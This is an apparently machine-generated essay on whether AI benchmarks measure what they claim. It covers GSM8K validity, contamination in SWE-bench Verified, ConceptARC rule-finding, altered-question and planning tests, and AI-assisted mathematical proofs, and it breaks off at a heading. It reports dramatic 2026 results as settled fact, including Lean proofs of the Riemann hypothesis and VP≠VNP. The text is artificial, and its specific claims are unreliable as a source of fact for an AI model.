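A low score, like a high one, can have more than one explanation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and all the models did badly. Some researchers wondered whether life is unpredictable, but to conclude that, they would have to rule out other causes, such as too few families in the data or missing information about them.

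### Four kinds of evidence about one benchmark

GSM8K is a well-known set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, like the question about the baker's rolls. Its creators said it was useful for probing the informal reasoning of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines the benchmark in detail, and GSM8K illustrates four standard types of validity well.

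*Content validity* is how well a test's tasks represent everything the construct covers. GSM8K covers grade-school math problems fairly well, since its writers worked from a varied set of prompts. But it is a poor test of reasoning in general, because it has no tasks like judging a legal argument or finding out why an engine won't start.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores predict later performance at something else. A company that wants a model to check invoices could try ten models and see whether those with higher GSM8K scores find more errors. If they do, the company can use the scores to choose its next model, even if nobody knows what GSM8K measures.

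*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. One of the easiest ways to check it is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Models did significantly worse on one such set than on the original questions. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason, so at least part of the original score probably came from familiarity with the questions.

*Discriminant validity* means that a test's scores don't agree too closely with measures of different constructs. GSM8K's creators acknowledged that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The questions also require arithmetic. If GSM8K scores correlated perfectly with scores on a reading test, we would have little reason to call it a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, which the scoring software then evaluates.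 A model could answer the baker question with 4 × 12 − 19 and wouldn't lose a point through bad arithmetic.

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but its creators should have explained more clearly how this relates to logical reasoning. This illustrates Messick's point that the same scores can support one interpretation better than another.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

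Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as an illustration in a much larger review. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained the word "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that didn't fit the subject, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

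| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (share of those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |

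Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition (78.2% × 52.2%). Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from someone's request.

The lack of statistics is probably the easiest problem to fix. Without an uncertainty estimate, readers can't tell whether a lead of a few points is due to chance.

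The percentages in the review are uncertain. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Most papers had only one main reviewer. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, including some of the best-known ones.

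*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) concludes from this and other research that many benchmarks are "largely useless" and misleading. This goes too far, because a benchmark can measure something well even if its authors never explain why. The review does show that many authors failed to give evidence of validity, so readers often have no good reason to trust that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

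AI researchers can't ensure that a score shows an ability just by borrowing a test from psychology. Ulrich Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure validity with a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

Branford and Kraft recommend a procedure from Hanna Wallach and colleagues that resembles Carnap's explication. In it, researchers choose a precise version of a concept, such as mathematical ability, before they design a test. An engineer who needs accurate calculations and a scientist comparing machines with people may need different versions of the concept, and therefore different tests.

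### When people and machines take the same exam

A test can be valid for people and invalid for machines. A test has measurement invariance across the two groups if a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chance of getting each question right. Suppose a pupil and a model are equally good at algebra, but the pupil has a 60% chance of solving one problem and the model has a 90% chance because the problem was in its training data. The same score would then indicate different levels of ability.

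The AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, doesn't allow calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. This is reasonable for people, because the exam is about mathematical ideas and a contestant who understands the method could handle harder numbers with a calculator. But Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on such problems wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

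Examiners also rarely ask the same question in several ways, because they assume that someone who can solve one version can solve the others. Language models have sometimes failed when researchers made small changes to the wording. Researchers would have to check that examiners' assumptions about people also hold for a model before concluding from its exam score that it has the ability being tested.

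A test score can also understate an ability. In the benchmark review, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a special format, such as one that other software can read. A model that solves a problem but puts a bracket in the wrong place may get no credit, although a human marker would probably overlook the mistake.

The standard way to check a test for bias between groups is to compare people with the same total score and look for questions that are much easier for one group. The same method can compare pupils with AI models. Suppose that among pupils and models that get half of an exam right, 30% of the pupils and 90% of the models solve question 7. The question may be easier for the models because its solution is all over the internet. But this method works only if most questions are fair. If the models have seen all the questions, their total scores are too high as well, and no single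 question will stand out. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as results on a newly written exam.

Messick holds that only evidence can show whether scores mean the same thing in different groups, and that the question is never permanently settled. Exam scores may still be useful for comparing two models with similar training. They are much weaker evidence that a model scoring above 99% of contestants is better at mathematics than they are.

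### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks ought to avoid some of these problems, because they can use real work and a computer can check whether the program runs. The best-known one, SWE-bench, came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, such as a bug, and has to change the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests it doesn't see, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

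Some of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them. Three engineers looked at each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon used it routinely to advertise new models.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

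In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and could reject correct solutions. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description. A programmer who fixed the problem but called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

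The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems out of 500, or 16%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. If the other problems are all sound, an excellent programmer who had never seen the solutions might score about 84%, close to what the best models already scored.

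Models could score higher by remembering the solutions, and there was evidence that they remembered some. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

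OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact correction, including the line numbers.

The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that nobody could infer, a good programmer fails but a model that remembers the original solution passes. Near the top of the scale, scores could therefore differ because some models had more exposure to the answers, which Borsboom's definition rules out. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

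OpenAI sells one of the competing products, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But the problems and tests are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" too. Epoch AI's scores had risen significantly that month after an upgrade to the harness and other settings, which is another reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points.

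None of this shows that the models were bad at programming. OpenAI still thinks the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. The scores could show that a model that solved 70% of the problems was a better programmer than one that solved 20%, but be useless for choosing between models that solved 79% and 81%.

### Benchmarks of "general" ability

SWE-bench Verified at least had a fairly definite subject. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

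Raji and colleagues compare this museum to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. ImageNet's creators said it had the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of "the image world". GLUE's creators presented it as a step towards general-purpose language technology. Raji and colleagues argue that such collections are always finite and specific, and that their creators often choose tasks because the data are easy to get, not because the tasks are important according to a theory of vision or language.

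A finite set of tasks could measure a broad ability if it were a fair sample of the tasks that require that ability, just as a pollster can learn a lot about a country from a fair sample of a thousand people. But the pollster knows what the population is, whereas nobody has a list of all the tasks that require language understanding or knows how much each should count, so a benchmark's creators can't draw a fair sample of them. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes, such as measuring how well a system transcribes speech.

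### What rankings can show

Benchmarks became popular partly because researchers' promises were unreliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 the leading AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students a summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". After many such disappointments, the US defence research agency DARPA began in the late 1980s to judge projects by their results on fixed problems, using test data that the systems hadn't seen.

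The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but points out that they have driven real progress. They did so even though researchers ignored the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away, putting the tests online and competing for years to score higher on them.

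Hardt's explanation is that model rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves. CIFAR-10 contains tiny images in ten classes, while ImageNet is far larger and more varied, yet popular models rank in largely the same order on both. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main types of ImageNet model on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But the percentages of correct answers don't carry over even between similar datasets.

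A ranking on ImageNet is good evidence that one method of building image classifiers is better than another, including for pictures outside ImageNet. Similarly, mercury and alcohol thermometers show the same bath as hotter, even when their readings differ. But the ranking doesn't support the claim that a model recognizes 90% of objects, or that it sees as well as a person.

Hardt doesn't think this defence applies so easily to language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every model learned from the same data, but language models learn from different collections of text, so a worse model may score higher because it has had more practice for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it changes the question from how good a model is now to how good it would be after equal preparation, which is closer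 to what Chollet wants to measure.

Rankings are also less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones, much as a minor candidate can change who wins an election. A ranking on one test may not hold on another, as the comparison of ARC-AGI with LMArena showed.

A benchmark may reliably show which of two models is better at a set of reasoning problems without showing whether either of them can reason. Similarly, lining up a class of children by height shows who is tallest, but not whether any of them can reach the top shelf.

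## Do reasoning tests measure reasoning?

Whether a model can reason depends on what we mean by reasoning. Judged by results, a system reasons if it reliably reaches correct conclusions from the information it has, but we can also judge it by process and require that it reach them in a certain way. Suppose a sign says that the ferry doesn't run when the wind is above 40 knots, and it's now at 50. One passenger works out that there will be no ferry, and another, who can't read the sign, repeats what the first one said. As long as they stand next to each other, a test of their answers can't distinguish them.

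People who judge by process also disagree about which process to require. Some ask only that a system work out its answers instead of remembering or copying them, while others want it to use the same concepts a person would. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) contrasts reasoning like humans with just producing text that looks like reasoning. But a model might also work out its answers in a way that no human would.

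### Clever Hans

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from the case of a German horse called Clever Hans (*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, 2026). In the early 1900s, Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music, answering by tapping a hoof. Observers first suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans could perform without the trainer. An official study in 1904 concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine.

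The psychologist Oscar Pfungst considered another explanation, that Hans was watching the questioner's face. Both explanations predict that Hans will get ordinary questions right, so asking him a thousand more of them would have been no help. Pfungst needed situations where the predictions differed:

| Situation | If Hans calculates | If Hans watches faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questioner knows the answer, and Hans can see their face | Right | Right | Right |
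| The questioner doesn't know the answer | Right | Wrong | Hans couldn't answer |
| Hans can't see the questioner's face | Right | Wrong | Hans couldn't answer |

Pfungst concluded in 1907 that the horse Hans couldn't count. Questioners' expressions changed slightly and involuntarily when Hans had tapped enough times, and he stopped when he saw the change. Even when Pfungst tried to keep his own face still, Hans could read it.

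Testing Hans without his trainer was a control experiment too, but it ruled out only signals from the trainer, and Hans could still read the face of whoever asked the question. A control experiment can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of. A language model might similarly rely on familiar wording, or on a pattern in the questions that their writers never noticed.

### Mitchell's six principles

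Mitchell recommends six principles, mostly from research on babies and animals:

1. Beware of seeing human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the questions, to find out whether the ability carries over to new versions.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
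5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the system's mistakes, and don't ignore negative results.

A long dispute about babies illustrates the second principle. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. Five years later, another team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill. They varied which scenes included bouncing and found that infants preferred whichever shape appeared in the scene with it. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants had no preference. The first team challenged these results in 2015, but in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

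Mitchell says this kind of exchange is common in psychology but rare in AI, where researchers often report a score and move on. A company may also have replaced the model by the time anyone publishes a reply.

### ConceptARC: the right answer for the wrong reason

Mitchell's group applied several of these principles to puzzles like Chollet's, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

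The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words. The models saw one version as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and another as images. The researchers compared the results with earlier data from people, who had seen images. They then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

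| | Right answers, text | Right answers, images | Intended rule, among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% (text) |
| People | Not tested | 73% | 91.1% (images) |

The models in this table could write and run short programs. Given the tasks as text, o3 answered slightly more of them correctly than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule with over a quarter of those correct answers.

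In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, which stood for colours, put them in order and take the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it had nothing to do with the middle. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong answer. The numbers were only labels, and someone who saw the colours would have no reason to put them in order.

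The scores overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were presented as text, but understated it when they were presented as images. With images, the models often misjudged the size of a grid, and o3 answered only 29.2% of the puzzles correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini answered 5.8% correctly but stated the intended rule for 23.5%.

This conclusion depends on whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time, even when the answer was wrong. This is good evidence, though a model could find an answer some other way and then make up a rule to fit it. The models weren't very consistent either. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

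The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks. The 91.1% leaves out nearly a fifth of people's right answers, because the rules for them were missing or too unclear to classify. People clearly stated the intended rule for 74% of all their right answers, which is close to the models' figures. Overall, o3 got both the answer and the rule right on about 55% of the text puzzles (0.756 × 0.727). For people, the figure is between 54% and 68%, depending on what the unclear rules meant. People might also have used odd numerical rules if they had seen grids of numbers, but nobody has tested this.

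A model can reason well and still arrive at an unintended rule. If the rule fits every example, the examples allow it, though the puzzles also assume that solvers will prefer simple rules. ConceptARC therefore provides evidence about whether models use human concepts, the stricter of the two requirements on process. It is much weaker evidence that models don't work out their answers at all, since Claude is very unlikely to have remembered its strange rule from somewhere else.

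### Altered questions

Another kind of control experiment changes a question in a way that shouldn't matter to anyone who can reason. In 2023, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on several tests of analogy. One question was "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" The obvious answer is *pqrt*.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell then made up new alphabets, either by moving some letters or by replacing letters with symbols. Suppose *e* and *m* swap places, so that the alphabet begins *a, b, c, d, m, f*. Now *bcd* should change to *bcm*, but a solver who relies on the usual alphabet will say *bce*. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The original researchers replied that models could solve such questions too, and showed that a version of GPT-4 did so when it could write and run code. Their reply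 was reasonable, because keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar alphabet is a separate skill from seeing an analogy.

Researchers at Apple altered arithmetic questions in a similar way in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024). In some, they added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. If the question about the baker's rolls adds that five of them are slightly smaller than the others, the answer is still 29, but a model that subtracts every number in the question will answer 24. Remarks like this reduced models' scores by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out long working before answering, lost less than a fifth of its score.

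Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones can still depend on familiar material. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. Its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run, and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They infer that the model had adapted too closely to the digits, probably through training on such puzzles. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder for a model to read, which would have nothing to do with reasoning.

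A 14-point drop is a good reason to distrust GPT-5.2's original score. But with symbols in place of the usual digits, the model still did about as well as the average person, who solves 64% of these puzzles. Its score should have fallen much further if it had depended entirely on having seen the digits before. Altered questions can show how much of a score depends on familiarity, but rarely that all of it does.

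### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published a more general criticism, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They tested "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need at least 7 and 10 discs need at least 1,023.

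The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less working, though they had room for more. Telling them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had serious limits as general reasoners, and many people took this to mean that the models weren't reasoning at all.

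A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models could write in one answer. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, were impossible to solve within the rules because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scoring counted these as the models' failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, models did well.

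Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and no conclusion about reasoning should depend on them. But these faults don't explain all the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the researchers' limit of 64,000, but the models were already failing at around ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31.

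The program isn't decisive evidence for the models either, because textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming for decades and a model could have remembered the program. But a person who understands the method perfectly would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason. The Apple study showed that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures. To rule out memory as an explanation for success, we need problems whose answers the models can't have seen.

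### Problems without known answers

Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of mathematics problems at the level of professional research. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the test as saturated. Most of the problems are unpublished, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the original ones, so the score alone can't completely rule out that the model was already familiar with some of them.

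The physics results are harder to explain that way. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right, at an average cost of less than $3. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers initially marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. A model that had seen those solutions would have repeated the mistakes.

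Problems that nobody has solved provide the best control, because there is no solution to memorize. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes one result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, even finding a good approximate solution is extremely hard. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

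On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which is about how regularly prime numbers occur, since 1859. If every whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis says that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

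The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- Dozens of people ran the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement.
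- Several separately written programs checked the logic. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that computing a quantity called the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the determinant, which looks very similar but is easy to compute. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers had regarded this since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the central open problem of computer science. The two proofs arrive at different minimum numbers of operations, so they probably use different arguments.

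### What the proofs establish

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, so a proof that passes is reasoning, if we judge reasoning by its results. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that no AI proof with a Lean certificate has had to be withdrawn, though several without one have been.

The proofs also meet the modest requirement on process, that a system work out its answers. Nobody had thought of these proofs before, whereas Block's lookup table deserved no credit for its sensible replies because people had already thought of them. Blind guessing can't explain the proofs either, even with Lean to reject the mistakes. With only two options for each of 17 million lines, there would be 2^17,000,000 combinations to try, so something must have guided the search.

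A more subtle objection is that models solve problems by adapting solutions to similar ones, which Mitchell, borrowing a term from Subbarao Kambhampati, calls "approximate retrieval". Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the mathematician Terence Tao describes a range of cases. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other, it combines known techniques in ways that can count as research. Human mathematicians also build on known techniques, so if adapting them to prove the Riemann hypothesis is only retrieval, a lot of human mathematics is too.

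It is less clear how much of the reasoning was the model's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Gary Marcus (2026) emphasizes that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that supports part of this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, but Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested a crucial quantity in the argument.

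OpenAI's October results involved much less guidance. Mowshowitz reported that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Reporting a success rate also answers one of Tao's complaints, that companies announce their successes but not their failures.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test on 68 open problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Five models worked without human help on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four solved none. This shows that models rarely solve such problems alone on a budget like this, but not that they can't reason, since human mathematicians hadn't solved any of the 68 either.

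None of these results shows that models reason as people do. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without an AI's help and called its central construction "some alien craziness", though she thought there might be a more natural proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. These proofs resemble the strange rules in ConceptARC on a far larger scale, except that a computer has confirmed that they work. But a bizarre proof may still come from a process that is partly like ours, and a model's explanation may be much harder to follow than the idea behind it.

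In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that mathematicians have traditionally been able to understand and share proofs, whereas a computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it concerns the readers' understanding. A correct argument is still more than a guess, even if nobody can follow it.

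Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison is unfair in one way, because people also use Claude to write software and letters. But Marcus is right that mathematics is unusual in having a program, Lean, that can check every step. No such program exists for a model that interprets a contract or diagnoses an illness. People who rely on its conclusion may have to judge the reasoning themselves, which is much harder if the reasoning doesn't use concepts they recognize.

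## Do planning tests measure planning?

Most plans are easier to check than a diagnosis or a legal opinion, because we can go through the steps and see whether they lead to the goal. But a plan that works may not have come from planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results. Suppose Anna has to take a bus and then a train to the airport. If she works out from the timetables that the 8:10 bus would arrive too late for the train, and takes the 7:40 instead, she is planning. If she takes the 7:40 only because it worked last month, she is remembering a plan. She could also take the first bus that comes, decide the rest on the way, and with luck still catch her flight.

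A test of planning therefore has to rule out both recall and trial and error carried out in the world. Someone who tries several routes in their head and rejects the bad ones is still planning, because they are predicting results, as a chess program does when it examines moves before playing one.

### Four blocks

Researchers first tested language models mostly on everyday tasks, such as making tea. Valmeekam (2022), in *PlanBench*, objected that it is hard to tell whether a model is planning such a task or retrieving the answer from its knowledge of the world. *PlanBench* instead uses the kinds of puzzles found at the International Planning Competition, where programmers compare planning software. The best-known kind involves stacking blocks.

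Suppose there are four blocks. C is on top of A, while A, B and D are on the table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. The goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, and C on D. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Take C off A.
2. Put C on D.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

This plan builds the tower from the bottom up. A solver who instead works through the three parts of the goal in the order stated will first put A on B, then have to take it off again to move B. That route takes 16 actions. To find the shorter plan, the solver has to predict that completing one part of the goal too early will get in the way later.

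A model may have read many solutions to block puzzles, so as a control, researchers also test it on the same problem with meaningless names. The ordinary version might include the rule "You can stack one block on another if you are holding the first and the second is clear." In the renamed version, the rule would be "You can *grell* one *fip* to another if the first is *mosk* and the second is *tarn*." The logic is the same, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both. A model that relies on what it has read about blocks should do much worse on the renamed version.

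### From zero to 245

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early language models did little better than chance on the standard puzzles, and that their performance collapsed when researchers changed the names in them. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a language model shouldn't plan alone and proposed pairing it with a separate program that checks its plans.

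Newer reasoning models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight areas such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks, but some of the new ones have as many as 477 and need more than 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use tools. A program checked every plan and accepted any that reached the goal, however long.

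| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the tracks at the 2023 planning competition, so this is a strong result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the order of the top two depends on the choice of problems. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems in the Childsnack area, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that area, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. It also solved 31 problems about planetary rovers to Gemini's 16, typically within seconds on a single processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of expensive chips. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since this test.

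### What the new names rule out

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* argues that the drop on renamed problems confirms that models use their knowledge of the world instead of searching for a plan. It is reasonable to suspect this of DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its successes. But it can't be the main explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes, because the model lost less than 6% of them. Unfamiliar names would probably also slow down people who were certainly planning.

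The control has a weakness, though, because a model may still recognize a renamed puzzle. Gemini's written working shows that it often did so from the puzzle's structure. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 60% of a set of renamed problems, but on 98% after researchers asked it to translate the names back into meaningful ones. Meaningful names clearly helped, and the model could recover much of the meaning from the renamed problems.

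Corrêa and colleagues' results suggest that Gemini didn't depend much on recognition. It regularly recognized four of the eight areas and never recognized the other four. With the new names, it lost seven problems in each group, out of 104 in the recognized areas and 141 in the others. If it had depended on recognition, the new names should have hurt it much more in the areas it didn't recognize.

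A test with new names also can't distinguish planning from following a general recipe. With blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. In the four-block example this takes eight actions instead of six, but it always works, and the solver never has to compare two plans. Many people would do the same, which is sensible when any valid plan will do, but it requires less foresight than the length of the plan suggests.

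One remedy is to add a rule that blocks the recipe. In the four-block example, if no more than three blocks may be on the table at once, the eight-action plan breaks the rule but the six-action plan still works. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that added constraints reduced the performance of DeepSeek's models by more than 50% on large block problems. Another remedy is to require the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planning programs still have a decisive advantage on that task.

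### METR's time horizon

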